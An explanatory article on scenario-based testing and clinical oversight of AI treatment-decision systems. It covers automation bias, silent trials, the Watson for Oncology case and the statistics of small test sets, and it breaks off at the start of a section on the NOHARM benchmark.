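# Scenario-based testing and clinical oversight of AI systems that advise on treatment

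## Treatment-decision systems, test scenarios and the people who oversee them

A treatment-decision system is software that recommends, ranks or carries out a treatment or care decision for a particular patient. It uses much of the information a clinician would want, such as age, symptoms, diagnoses, test results, current medicines, and sometimes the free text of a doctor's note or a patient's message. Its output might be a ranked list of chemotherapy regimens, a dose, a renewed prescription, or advice to go to an emergency department. Software that only names a disease or estimates a risk does not make a treatment decision, although the distinction is less clear in practice because a high enough risk score often triggers treatment.

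Early systems applied rules that specialists had written, and later ones learned patterns from patient records. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and produce text in reply, have widened the range again, because a single model will offer advice on nearly any complaint. This breadth makes them harder to test than a program that adjusts the dose of one drug, for which there is a fairly natural list of situations to try.

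Much of the testing relies on scenarios, which are distinct clinical situations used as test cases. A vignette is the written text that presents a scenario to a system or a clinician. The reference answer is the decision defined in advance as correct, based on expert judgment or guidelines. If a tester adds spelling mistakes to a vignette about chest pain, the result is a variant of the same scenario, and it adds less information than a new scenario would.

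### Who decides, and who can stop a decision

Some systems only advise clinicians. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) places such software two steps above passive instruments, at a level where the clinician approves or rejects each recommendation and the software changes nothing by itself.

Other systems draft or even issue orders, and a clinician checks the result. The timing of the check matters a good deal, because once an order has taken effect, a doctor can only limit the damage from an error, not prevent it. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (2026) proposes explicit thresholds that separate what the software may do automatically (monitoring laboratory values, spotting missing tests) from what needs a clinician's confirmation and what it must escalate.

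A system acts alone when no clinician looks at the individual decision. In practice, this includes a chatbot that tells someone at home how urgently to seek care, even if its maker describes the output as information. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (2026) puts patient-facing information in the second-lowest of four risk tiers, on the grounds that errors there do not directly drive clinical decisions. That tier seems too low for advice on urgency, because the patient may act on it without asking anyone else.

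Greater autonomy also changes what overseers have to check. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) contrasts models that give a single output for review with agents that start chains of actions lasting hours or days. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026), existing governance frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should increase with autonomy.

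The attending clinician, the qualified clinician responsible for the patient, accepts, changes or rejects the system's advice. Funer and Wiesing (2024) argue in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* that doctors hold this authority only to serve the patient's health and well-being. They think it could rightly be reduced if some other means served patients better, but that doctors still need it given the present limits of AI tools. To exercise it, they argue, doctors need enough information about the system and its output, enough competence to weigh that output, and real freedom to depart from it in justified cases. Regulators also attach legal conditions to clinician review, which are most restrictive when time is short. An attending clinician can stop a faulty recommendation for one patient, but the system may give the same recommendation for others.

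An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews research on people before it starts. It can refuse a study, require changes or halt one already under way, and its procedures matter most for unproven treatments. But it oversees only research, so a hospital that buys a treatment-decision system and uses it in ordinary care may never have to submit it to an ethics board.

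A hospital ethics committee, a different body despite the similar name, advises on the care of individual patients, for example when a family and a doctor disagree about continuing treatment. Its advice is usually not binding, so it can stop a treatment only by persuading those with the power to stop it.

### Two kinds of error and automation bias

An error of omission leaves out an action the patient needs, as when a man describes crushing chest pain and the system suggests antacids without recommending an ECG. An error of commission recommends a harmful action, such as penicillin for a patient whose record lists a severe penicillin allergy. Under-triage, which means assigning a patient a less urgent level of care than the reference answer does, is normally an omission because the system fails to recommend a prompt examination.

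Overseers are there to catch both wrong recommendations and omissions. One reason they fail is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own evidence should lead one to reject it. For example, a doctor who has read in the chart that a patient is allergic to penicillin may sign an order for it anyway because the system has been right all week. Omissions are probably harder to catch, because a doctor can see a wrong drug on the screen and object to it, but has to think of a missing heart tracing without a prompt.

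A bias towards deferring to the software can be mistaken for better decision-making. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of cancer software, lists a study of OncoDoc2, a guideline-based system for breast cancer. Agreement between the system and the doctors' meetings was 72.9% without the software and 93.4% with it. The agreement rate cannot show whether the doctors followed the guidelines more faithfully, which was the aim, or had begun to defer to the software.

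### Three settings

Routine care, emergencies and unproven treatments call for different tests, because time, numbers of patients and settled knowledge differ so much between them.

In routine care, guidelines cover most common decisions and patients are plentiful, so testers can gather many cases and score the system's advice against a fairly firm standard. But most of these decisions are easy, so a system can do very well on average and still miss the rare patient whose tiredness is caused by leukaemia.

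In an emergency, clinicians may have only minutes to decide, and delay itself does harm. The reference answer for a test scenario then depends on timing. Fluids that help a patient with sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to infection) in the first hour may hurt the same patient a day later. The survey of healthcare agents puts direct and time-critical actions in its top risk tier, above advice that a clinician signs off. Evidence is also limited. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (2025), a review of software for patients whose lungs are failing, found six eligible studies among 5,987 citations.

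When a treatment is unproven, testers can't check whether the system chose the best option, because nobody knows which one that is. They can still check whether it respects known contraindications (reasons that rule a treatment out) and whether it states how weak the evidence is.

Unproven software and unproven treatments are separate concerns, since a new AI system may recommend a drug that doctors have prescribed for fifty years. In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) classify use of the software as standard, innovative or experimental according to risk, and ask for closer human oversight, research ethics approval and stronger evidence as the risk rises.

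### The ladder of evidence

Evidence about a treatment-decision system comes from six kinds of study, which can be roughly ordered from tests on paper to studies with patients. Developers do not always follow this order, and some skip stages.

Written vignettes are the lowest level of test scenario. They are cheap and harmless, and they let a tester present dangerous situations that a clinic might see once in ten years, or change one detail to see whether the advice changes. They can expose missing knowledge, overlooked danger signs and sensitivity to wording. But whoever writes a vignette has already picked out the facts that matter, which is a large part of a doctor's work, and a set of vignettes does not show how often each situation occurs in clinics. A small set also leaves a wide confidence interval, the range of true error rates compatible with the result.

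Recorded cases include missing values, contradictory notes and patients with several diseases, so they can show how a system handles ordinary documentation and an ordinary mix of patients. They cannot directly show what would have happened under a treatment the patient never received. Statisticians try to fill that gap with off-policy evaluation, which uses data from past patients to estimate how people would have fared if the system's choices had governed their care. It is one of two methods that *AI as an intervention* (2025) singles out for use before a costly trial. The estimate depends on the record containing the reasons for the doctors' original choices, but doctors often don't record impressions such as that a patient "looked ill".

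In simulation studies, clinicians work through cases with and without the system's advice. Researchers deliberately make some of the advice wrong to measure how often clinicians follow it and how long they take to check it. In a letter reported by the trade publication HealthExec, surgery professor Peter McCulloch and colleagues said such work is needed because nobody can assume that users' decisions will mirror the algorithm's recommendations. The weakness of simulation is that participants know no patient can die, so they may be more alert, or more careless, than on a night shift.

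Silent running tests the system on live patients' data as it arrives, without showing the output to the treating clinicians. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from a children's hospital in Toronto, where a model used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys would need surgery. On recorded cases, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning that it had a 90% chance of ranking a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery above one that did not. On new patients, between August and December 2020, it flagged every kidney as needing surgery and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

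The team first suspected that the score was low because the new patients were younger and more often had an obstructed right kidney. Adjusting for age and side raised the score to only 0.51. The team then found that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to 0.85, and after retraining, the model reached 0.91 on a further group of patients. Neither vignettes nor more recorded cases from the old archive would have revealed the file-format problem.

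Silent running is a weaker test of treatment advice than of predictions. If the system would have chosen drug A and the doctor gave drug B, the patient's recovery is evidence about drug B. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all of them reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true on site. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that no formal guidelines exist for these trials, and that Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write some, would like the trials to become mandatory. In the United States, silent trials still involve an ethics board, usually through a faster form of review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*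 (2026).

In supervised use, clinicians see the system's advice and use it to treat real patients, on a small scale and under close monitoring. Researchers can now count overrides, delays, near misses and cases where the system gives no answer. McCulloch and colleagues consider it unethical to skip this step and go straight to large trials, because that would expose many patients to an unknown risk. However, supervised use measures the clinician and the system together, so a low rate of harm may mean that the advice was good or that clinicians kept correcting it. Without a comparison group, it also cannot show that patients did better than they would have without the system.

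A randomised trial assigns patients or clinics by chance to care with or without the system. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would explain points to the system as the cause. Of the stages of testing, this gives the strongest evidence that patients benefit. Such trials are expensive, however, and they will miss harms too rare to appear among the patients enrolled. A developer may also have replaced the software by the time the results appear. For that reason, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), which lays out a similar path for software that selects heart-rhythm drugs, includes surveillance in everyday use after the trial. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration are supported by a prospective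 clinical trial of any kind.

### How reference answers are made

Every level of testing that scores a system's advice as right or wrong needs a reference answer. That answer can come from a panel of specialists who judge each scenario separately and then settle their disagreements, from a published guideline, or from what the treating doctors decided. These methods can produce very different answers for the same scenario.

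The review of cancer software includes a study by Lin and colleagues of drug treatment after breast cancer surgery. The study compared guidelines with the decisions of a multidisciplinary team, or tumour board, in which surgeons, oncologists, pathologists and radiologists agree on a plan. On a broad reading of the board's advice, the American NCCN guidelines favoured chemotherapy for 97% of the patients for whom the board wanted it, but agreed with the board on only 12% of the patients it would have spared. For the European ESMO guidelines, the figures were 55% and 78%. A system that reproduced the NCCN guidelines perfectly would therefore appear to recommend chemotherapy too often when scored against this board, and one that copied the board would appear to recommend it too rarely when scored against those guidelines.

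A high rate of agreement with doctors is evidence that a system makes decisions like theirs. If the doctors were wrong, making the same mistake counts as a success. An agreement rate also gives a trivial difference of preference the same weight as a lethal disagreement.

### A historical example: Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, in commercial use from 2015, shows what can go wrong when a system is judged mainly on its agreement with doctors. It belongs to an earlier generation of software, so its results are weak evidence of how accurate current systems are. Watson sorted cancer treatments into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended". By the end of 2015 it had taken in nearly 15 million pages of medical text. *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role of the physician* points out that its recommendations came from physicians at Memorial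 Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, who trained it on how to treat patients with particular characteristics, and not from its own reading of that text.

Hospitals compared Watson for Oncology's treatment choices with those of their own tumour boards. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine such studies with 2,463 patients. Agreement was 81.5% in the eight studies that counted either "Recommended" or "For consideration" as a match, and 52.7% across all nine when only "Recommended" counted. In seven studies with full data, the board had chosen a treatment that Watson marked "Not recommended" in 166 of 1,738 cases. The agreement rate cannot show whether the board's treatment was unsuitable in these cases or Watson's label was wrong.

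Agreement also varied by country. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence on novice and expert oncologists* cites breast cancer agreement rates of 93% in an Indian study, 79% in a Chinese one and 76% in a Thai one. Regional guidelines often explained the differences in Thailand, while money was the main reason in China.

In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM slides from the previous year. According to Advisory Board's summary of that report, *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), one or two physicians had trained Watson on a small number of cases that engineers had compiled, and nobody had used statistics to decide how many were needed. In one example, Watson recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug's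 label warns against giving it to patients with serious bleeding.

IBM called the account neither accurate nor timely, and Morris (2018) noted in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that no patients were harmed. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the unsafe recommendations had arisen in system testing and had never reached real patients. It also defended the invented cases, arguing that old records reflect old standards of care and that synthetic patients allow a wider range of treatments than one hospital gave. Both arguments are fair. If the hospital was right about the testing, the case of the bleeding man worked as a test scenario should, because it exposed an error of commission before the error could affect a patient. The defence does not address the number of cases or the number of doctors whose preferences went into them.

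## What a small number of test scenarios can show

Nobody calculated how many cases were needed to train Watson for Oncology, but the basic calculation for a test is simple. The tester marks each scenario as a pass or a fail, then works out the highest true failure rate at which the result would still be plausible. This section's example is an invented system that passes all 30 of its test scenarios: ten from routine care, ten emergencies and ten in which the treatment is unproven.

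### Thirty passes and no failures

Suppose the system would fail a share p of the patients it will be used for, and the scenarios are independent random draws from those patients. Its probability of passing one scenario is then 1 − p, and its probability of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. A system with a 20% failure rate would pass thirty scenarios in a row only about 0.12% of the time, so thirty passes are strong evidence against a failure rate that high. They are only weak evidence against a 5% failure rate, because a system with that rate would pass all thirty 21% of the time.

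Convention draws the line at a one-in-twenty chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived this limit for small early trials and warned against inferring that a treatment is harmless because nobody in a small group was harmed. For thirty passes, the one-sided 95% limit is 9.5%, meaning that a system with a true failure rate of 9.5% would still pass all thirty scenarios one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 9.5%, because that probability also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

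| Passes, with no failures | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | about 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 0.1% |

The last column uses an approximation that drug-safety specialists call the rule of three. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30, and the top row shows how it performs on a smaller sample. The same guidance advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. Similarly, finding no errors on vignettes means little if the scoring would have missed a wrong dose.

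The formula can be rearranged to give the number of consecutive passes needed to support a claim at 95% confidence: n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. Supporting a failure rate below 1% takes 299 passes, and a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. Any failure increases the number of tests needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of software that learns by trial and error, gives the figures for a 5% failure rate at a lower confidence of 90%: 45 tests with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. The same arithmetic applies to randomised trials of rare outcomes.

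The acceptable failure rate cannot be calculated. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats it as a normative decision for the responsible authority to make before testing starts, and compares it with aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A 1% rate might be tolerable for forgotten follow-up appointments, but it would be alarming for missed heart attacks, and thirty passes cannot rule out even a 9% rate.

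### When some scenarios fail

The textbook 95% confidence interval for a proportion is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language-model tests with many questions, where it works well. It is unreliable with thirty scenarios, where zero failures would give an interval of zero width and one failure would give a range from −3% to 10%.

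The Wilson interval avoids both absurdities. If k scenarios out of n fail, p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, the two-sided 95% interval is:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

One failure in thirty scenarios gives a 95% interval of 0.6% to 17% for the true failure rate, and three failures give 3.5% to 26%. With no failures, the upper end is 11%, slightly above the earlier 9.5%, mostly because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

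A real study of this size has similarly wide intervals. Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, asked eleven language models to sort thirty invented patients into three categories of heart risk. They measured agreement with a panel of cardiologists by weighted kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.69 (interval 0.44 to 0.84), and eight practising clinicians, pooled, scored 0.52 (interval 0.28 to 0.67). The study concludes that the best models "matched or exceeded" the average clinician, but the intervals overlap so much that I would not be very confident in the ranking.

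### Ten scenarios in each setting

The test shows less about any one setting than the pooled limit of 9.5% suggests. Ten passes in emergencies support a limit of 26% for emergencies, and passes in routine care lower it only if the tester assumes that the settings share a failure rate. For all three limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, each has to rise to about 34%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* similarly applies the rule of three to subgroups of patients by age and sex. Small subgroups are common in vignette studies. Ferreira Santos and colleagues, for example, had three patients with diabetes and one with inherited high cholesterol.

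The pooled figure is valid only for a population with a third of its patients in each setting, and no clinic has that mix. Suppose instead that 90% of decisions are routine, 9% are emergencies and 1% involve an unproven treatment. Each row below describes a system with a 5% chance of passing all thirty scenarios.

| True failure rates | Average with a third of patients in each setting | Average in the 90/9/1 clinic |
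|---|---|---|
| 9.5% in every setting | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 26% in routine care, none elsewhere | 8.6% | 23% |
| 26% in emergencies, none elsewhere | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| 26% with unproven treatments, none elsewhere | 8.6% | 0.3% |

Thirty passes are therefore compatible with an error rate of 23% across this clinic, far above the pooled limit. Reweighting can also make a dangerous system look good. In the third row, the clinic's average is 2.3%, yet one emergency patient in four gets the wrong advice. To support an error rate below 1% in each setting separately, a developer would need 299 passes in each, or 897 altogether.

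### Repeated runs and reworded vignettes

Because writing 897 scenarios is expensive, testers may instead run thirty scenarios thirty times each. This produces 900 responses but covers only thirty clinical situations. If the system has not learned that a certain drug is dangerous in kidney failure, it will probably give wrong advice for a patient with that condition, however the vignette is worded. If none of the thirty patients has kidney failure, repeating the scenarios will not reveal the error.

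Statisticians measure the overlap with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 when responses to the same scenario are no more alike than responses to different ones, and 1 when they are always identical. With m responses per scenario, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent responses by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the total number of responses divided by the design effect. Suppose a tester writes five versions of each of the thirty vignettes and the system passes all 150. If ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, and the 150 responses carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. The upper limit is then roughly 8%, whereas treating all 150 responses as independent would give 2%. Adding more versions of each vignette barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot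 exceed 30/0.8, or 37.5.

When every response passes, the data contain no variation from which to estimate ρ, so its value has to come from elsewhere. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1, which gives an effective sample size of thirty.

Correcting for related results can make the standard error much larger. Miller recalculated it for a mathematics test of 250 questions, each in ten languages, and found it was 1.9 times as large when translations of the same question were treated as related. For a reading test with many questions per passage, it was three times as large. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, used 225 vignettes in a total of 6,750 runs, and reports that treating every run as independent would have understated the standard errors by a factor of about 5.5.

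Medical studies do not always distinguish the number of responses from the number of separate cases. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) lists 135 trials per model, but these are 45 vignettes, each presented in three prompt versions. *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* collected 90 responses by giving five cases to three models under six prompting strategies. Its power calculation called for 64 responses per group. Each group had only 15, all from the same five cases, yet the study claims more than 90% power. The 64 emergency responses in a later test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, may also include repeated cases.

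The remedy is to treat the scenario as the unit of analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recalculates its results on random selections of questions, keeping all the paraphrases of each question together. Ferreira Santos and colleagues did the same with their vignettes, each of which had a Portuguese and an English version.

Asking each question more than once reduces the error due to chance in a single answer. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking it four times cuts the variance by half. No amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

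### One patient, five answers

Repeated runs are more useful for finding out whether a system gives the same patient the same advice twice. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, wrote four short vignettes about hospital patients, each ending in a yes-or-no decision. They gave each vignette to six models, using five fresh sessions per model, for a total of 120 responses. They chose decisions on which guidelines give little direction and doctors are known to disagree.

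| Decision | How the six models split |
|---|---|
| Transfuse a man with heart failure whose haemoglobin is just below the usual threshold | 4 transfuse, 2 observe |
| Restart a blood thinner two days after treatment of a bleeding ulcer | 3 restart, 3 hold |
| Discharge a man recovering from pneumonia whose kidney test has slightly worsened | 3 discharge, 3 delay |
| Give a substitute blood thinner around a procedure | 1 yes, 5 no |

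These are majority answers over five sessions, and the majorities were often narrow. Landon and colleagues scored consistency as the share of the five sessions that gave the more common answer. The lowest possible score for five yes-or-no answers is 0.60, because at least three must agree. Six of the 24 pairings of model and vignette had that score, and only twelve were unanimous. OpenEvidence, a product trained on biomedical literature, gave the same answer in all five sessions for each of the four vignettes. Even so, five identical answers are compatible with up to a 45% chance of a different answer in another session, and Landon and colleagues acknowledge that five sessions gave them little power to compare the models' consistency.

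These results do not measure error, because the vignettes had no reference answer. Consistency does not show that advice is sound, either. Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against discharge in all five sessions but consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. Landon and colleagues queried the models in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The same method can still be used on newer models, and it reveals variation that a doctor who asks only once would not see.

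An average score can also hide differences between runs, because answers that change from right to wrong can offset answers that change from wrong to right. *LiveClin* (2026), a large clinical benchmark, ran each model three times and found that overall accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point, but individual answers may have varied more. *LiveClin* also set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero for most models, whereas Landon and colleagues kept the default settings that a doctor would encounter.

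Methodologists disagree about that choice. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) lists temperature settings among the ways to minimise randomness. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for that purpose because it changes how the model behaves and can bias the score. Miller's advice seems right for a safety test, since patients will get the system at its working settings.

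### Many doctors and few cases

Studies of doctors who use AI have a similar problem. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial, led from Stanford, with 92 doctors and five written cases. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 alongside their normal resources, and half had only the normal resources. Expert panels had drawn up a scoring scheme for each case. Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% of the available points, and the others averaged 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2).

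The graders scored 375 case responses from the doctors, but these came from 92 people and five cases. Responses by one doctor resemble each other because some doctors are better or more thorough. Responses to one case resemble each other because some cases are harder. The analysis therefore gave doctors and cases a random effect each:

score = average + effect of GPT-4 + doctor's effect + case's effect + remaining error

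A random effect treats the doctors, or the cases, as a sample from a larger group and estimates how much members of that group differ. Without a random effect for cases, the analysis would treat two answers about the same patient as if they were about unrelated patients. Recruiting another thousand doctors would give a more precise estimate of how doctors perform on these five cases, but would add no information about how they would perform on a different case.

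The case effect in this trial accounted for differences in difficulty between cases. As Goh and colleagues describe the model, it did not allow the benefit of GPT-4 to vary by case, which matters for any claim about other patients. Suppose the benefit varied between cases with a standard deviation of 6 points, a figure invented for illustration. Having only five cases would then contribute a standard error of 6/√5, or 2.7 points. Combined with the standard error of 1.9 points implied by the published interval, this would give an interval of about 0 to 13 points.

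The trial used only five cases because no pilot participant finished more than that in an hour, and Goh and colleagues say that a wider variety of cases could give different results. A more serious limitation for safety is that the scoring gave credit for reasonable answers but deducted no points for wrong ones.

*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a separate trial with a different result. Fifty doctors worked on diagnosis, and access to GPT-4 made a difference of 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8. The two trials differed in task, scoring and cases, so nobody can tell which difference mattered.

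A study can survey many doctors but test few questions. In *Large Language Models' Clinical Decision-Making on When to Perform a Kidney Biopsy*, Toal, Hill and colleagues (2025) asked eight models eleven questions between March and June 2024 and compared the answers with those of 1,181 kidney doctors from 83 countries. The best two models each gave the doctors' most common answer to six of the eleven questions. The Wilson interval for that agreement runs from 28% to 79%, and surveying more doctors would not narrow it because the sample is the eleven questions. The most common answer was also a weak standard, since on one question fewer than a third of the doctors chose it.

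*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers a useful way to separate such claims. NIST's announcement of the paper, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A system that passes thirty scenarios has a benchmark accuracy of 100% on the tester's runs, but the 9.5% limit concerns generalized accuracy. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a study protocol, also addresses generalized accuracy. It treats its 100 vignettes as a sample from a larger bank and models the case as a random effect, with repeated runs nested within each case.

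### Comparing two systems

Hospitals often want to know which of two systems is safer. Giving both the same scenarios is more efficient than giving each its own set, because a hard case then counts against both. By Miller's formula, sharing the scenarios halves the variance of the difference between the two systems' scores if those scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

When scenarios are scored pass or fail, the standard way to compare two systems is McNemar's test, which uses only the scenarios on which their results differ. If the systems were equally good, which one failed each of those scenarios would be a coin toss. Suppose system A passes all thirty scenarios and system B fails three. The chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. B would have to fail six scenarios for the chance to fall below 5%, so a thirty-scenario test can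 miss a difference of five failures, or one scenario in six.

Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size. For 80% power to detect that one system fails 10% of cases and another 5%, a tester needs about 440 shared scenarios if the two systems' failures are unrelated. If the better system fails only where the worse one also fails, about 160 are enough. Smaller differences require far more scenarios. *GYROval* cites Miller's calculations that detecting a difference of three percentage points takes roughly 1,000 items. A tester who compares many systems also needs to correct for the number of comparisons, since one pair in twenty will differ "significantly" by luck.

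### Scenarios are chosen

Every limit so far assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the patients the system will advise, which is almost never true in vignette studies. One senior cardiologist wrote all thirty vignettes for Ferreira Santos and colleagues, and Landon and colleagues drew on situations common in their own urban teaching hospital. An author may favour textbook presentations, which make the system look better than it is, or memorable disasters, which make it look worse. The formula gives 9.5% either way, and neither a larger n nor a better interval corrects the bias.

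Weights can help when the tester knows how the test differs from practice, as with the 90/9/1 clinic. But they correct only for recorded differences. For example, the ten emergency vignettes may all feature patients who describe their symptoms clearly. Past patient records come closer to a random sample, although reweighting them to evaluate treatments the patients did not receive also shrinks the effective sample size. McKinney and colleagues recommend taking consecutive cases from a clinic, which at least keeps the test writer's preferences out of the selection.

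Test results are also less informative if the developer has seen the scenarios. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who have already calibrated a system to pass a zero-failure test. If a system has been calibrated to thirty known scenarios, thirty passes show only that the calibration worked on those thirty. Using published case reports as scenarios can have the same effect unintentionally, because a language model may have been trained on them.

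Recent work on unknown failures relaxes some of the assumptions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure not yet seen. The bound stays valid even if the tester checks it after every case and stops as soon as it looks low enough, a practice that would make an ordinary confidence interval unreliable. The basic method needs independent draws from real use. An extension allows test cases from a different source if the tester knows how that source differs from real use, but nobody knows this for a set of hand-written vignettes.

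### The case for small, hard test sets

Random sampling can miss rare dangers. If one consultation in 200 involves a particular danger, thirty randomly chosen consultations will include no example of it 86% of the time. A tester who wants to cover that danger has to deliberately select cases that involve it.

A single failure can refute a universal safety claim. For example, if a developer claims that its system never recommends penicillin to a patient with a recorded severe allergy, one such recommendation disproves the claim, even if the tester chose the patient on purpose. Before relying on the failure, the tester should reproduce it and have clinicians confirm the reference answer. The tester can't report the failure rate on cases chosen to be difficult as the rate that patients will face.

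Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates when one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. The paper comes from the research arm of a security company and concerns attempts to provoke harmful output, but the mathematics applies to other tests too. It compares two hypotheses, one with twice the failure rate of the other. With 520 trials and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence, while one failure multiplies them by 1.54. When failures are more common, a clean result is more surprising and becomes the stronger evidence. For a test of thirty scenarios, Kaur's formula gives the two results equal strength when the higher rate is about 2.3%. Most catastrophic errors that anyone would tolerate in a clinic should be rarer than that, so one failure would be stronger evidence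 than a clean result.

A small set can also provide reassurance, according to the same analysis. If a dangerous system fails a scenario 90% of the time and a safe one fails it 10% of the time, passing it divides the odds that the system is dangerous by nine. Kaur calculates that an ordinary test of rare failures, at a rate of one in a thousand, would need roughly 4,400 prompts to reduce the odds as much. Difficulty alone does not make a scenario useful, because if safe and dangerous systems both fail it 90% of the time, the result does not distinguish them.

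These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain for clinical scenarios. A tester could estimate them by running the scenarios on older systems with known faults, but a new system may be dangerous in a new way. The factors of nine multiply only if the tests are independent, so five rewordings of one hard case can't be counted as five tests.

### What the tester believed beforehand

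A Bayesian analysis combines the test result with a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test. It can then give the probability that the failure rate is below some figure, which is what most readers want from a confidence interval. A convenient prior is a beta distribution, which works like a set of imagined earlier results. If those results contain *a* failures and *b* passes, the expected failure rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*) before the test and *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*) after *n* real passes with no failures.

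| Prior (imagined failures and passes) | Expected rate, before and after 30 passes | Rate with 95% probability of being lower, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely (1 and 1) | 50%, then 3.1% | 95%, then 9.2% |
| Sceptical (2 and 8) | 20%, then 5.0% | 43%, then 12% |
| Trusting (1 and 99) | 1.0%, then 0.8% | 3.0%, then 2.3% |

With the first prior, the result is close to the 9.5% limit. The sceptic learns a great deal from thirty passes but still cannot exclude a failure rate of one in ten. The trusting tester ends with the lowest limit but has learned the least, because nearly all of the confidence came from the prior. A developer who reports a limit of 2.3% from thirty scenarios should therefore explain where the other 99 passes came from. Results from an earlier version of the software, or from a different group of patients, may not warrant full weight.

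## Routine consultations: the NOHARM test of 100 real cases

NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) tests treatment advice on 100 scenarios based on questions that doctors had asked about their own patients. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), most of them at Stanford and Harvard, describe it in *First, do NOHARM*. The July 2026 revision covers 45 language models and four clinical tools that search medical articles or guidelines before answering.

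The questions come from electronic consultations, in which a generalist writes to a specialist, who uses the patient's record to reply without seeing the patient. The consultations are routine in that few of the patients are in immediate danger, but the questions are harder than those in an average clinic visit because a doctor has already looked at the problem and asked for help.

### Building the test

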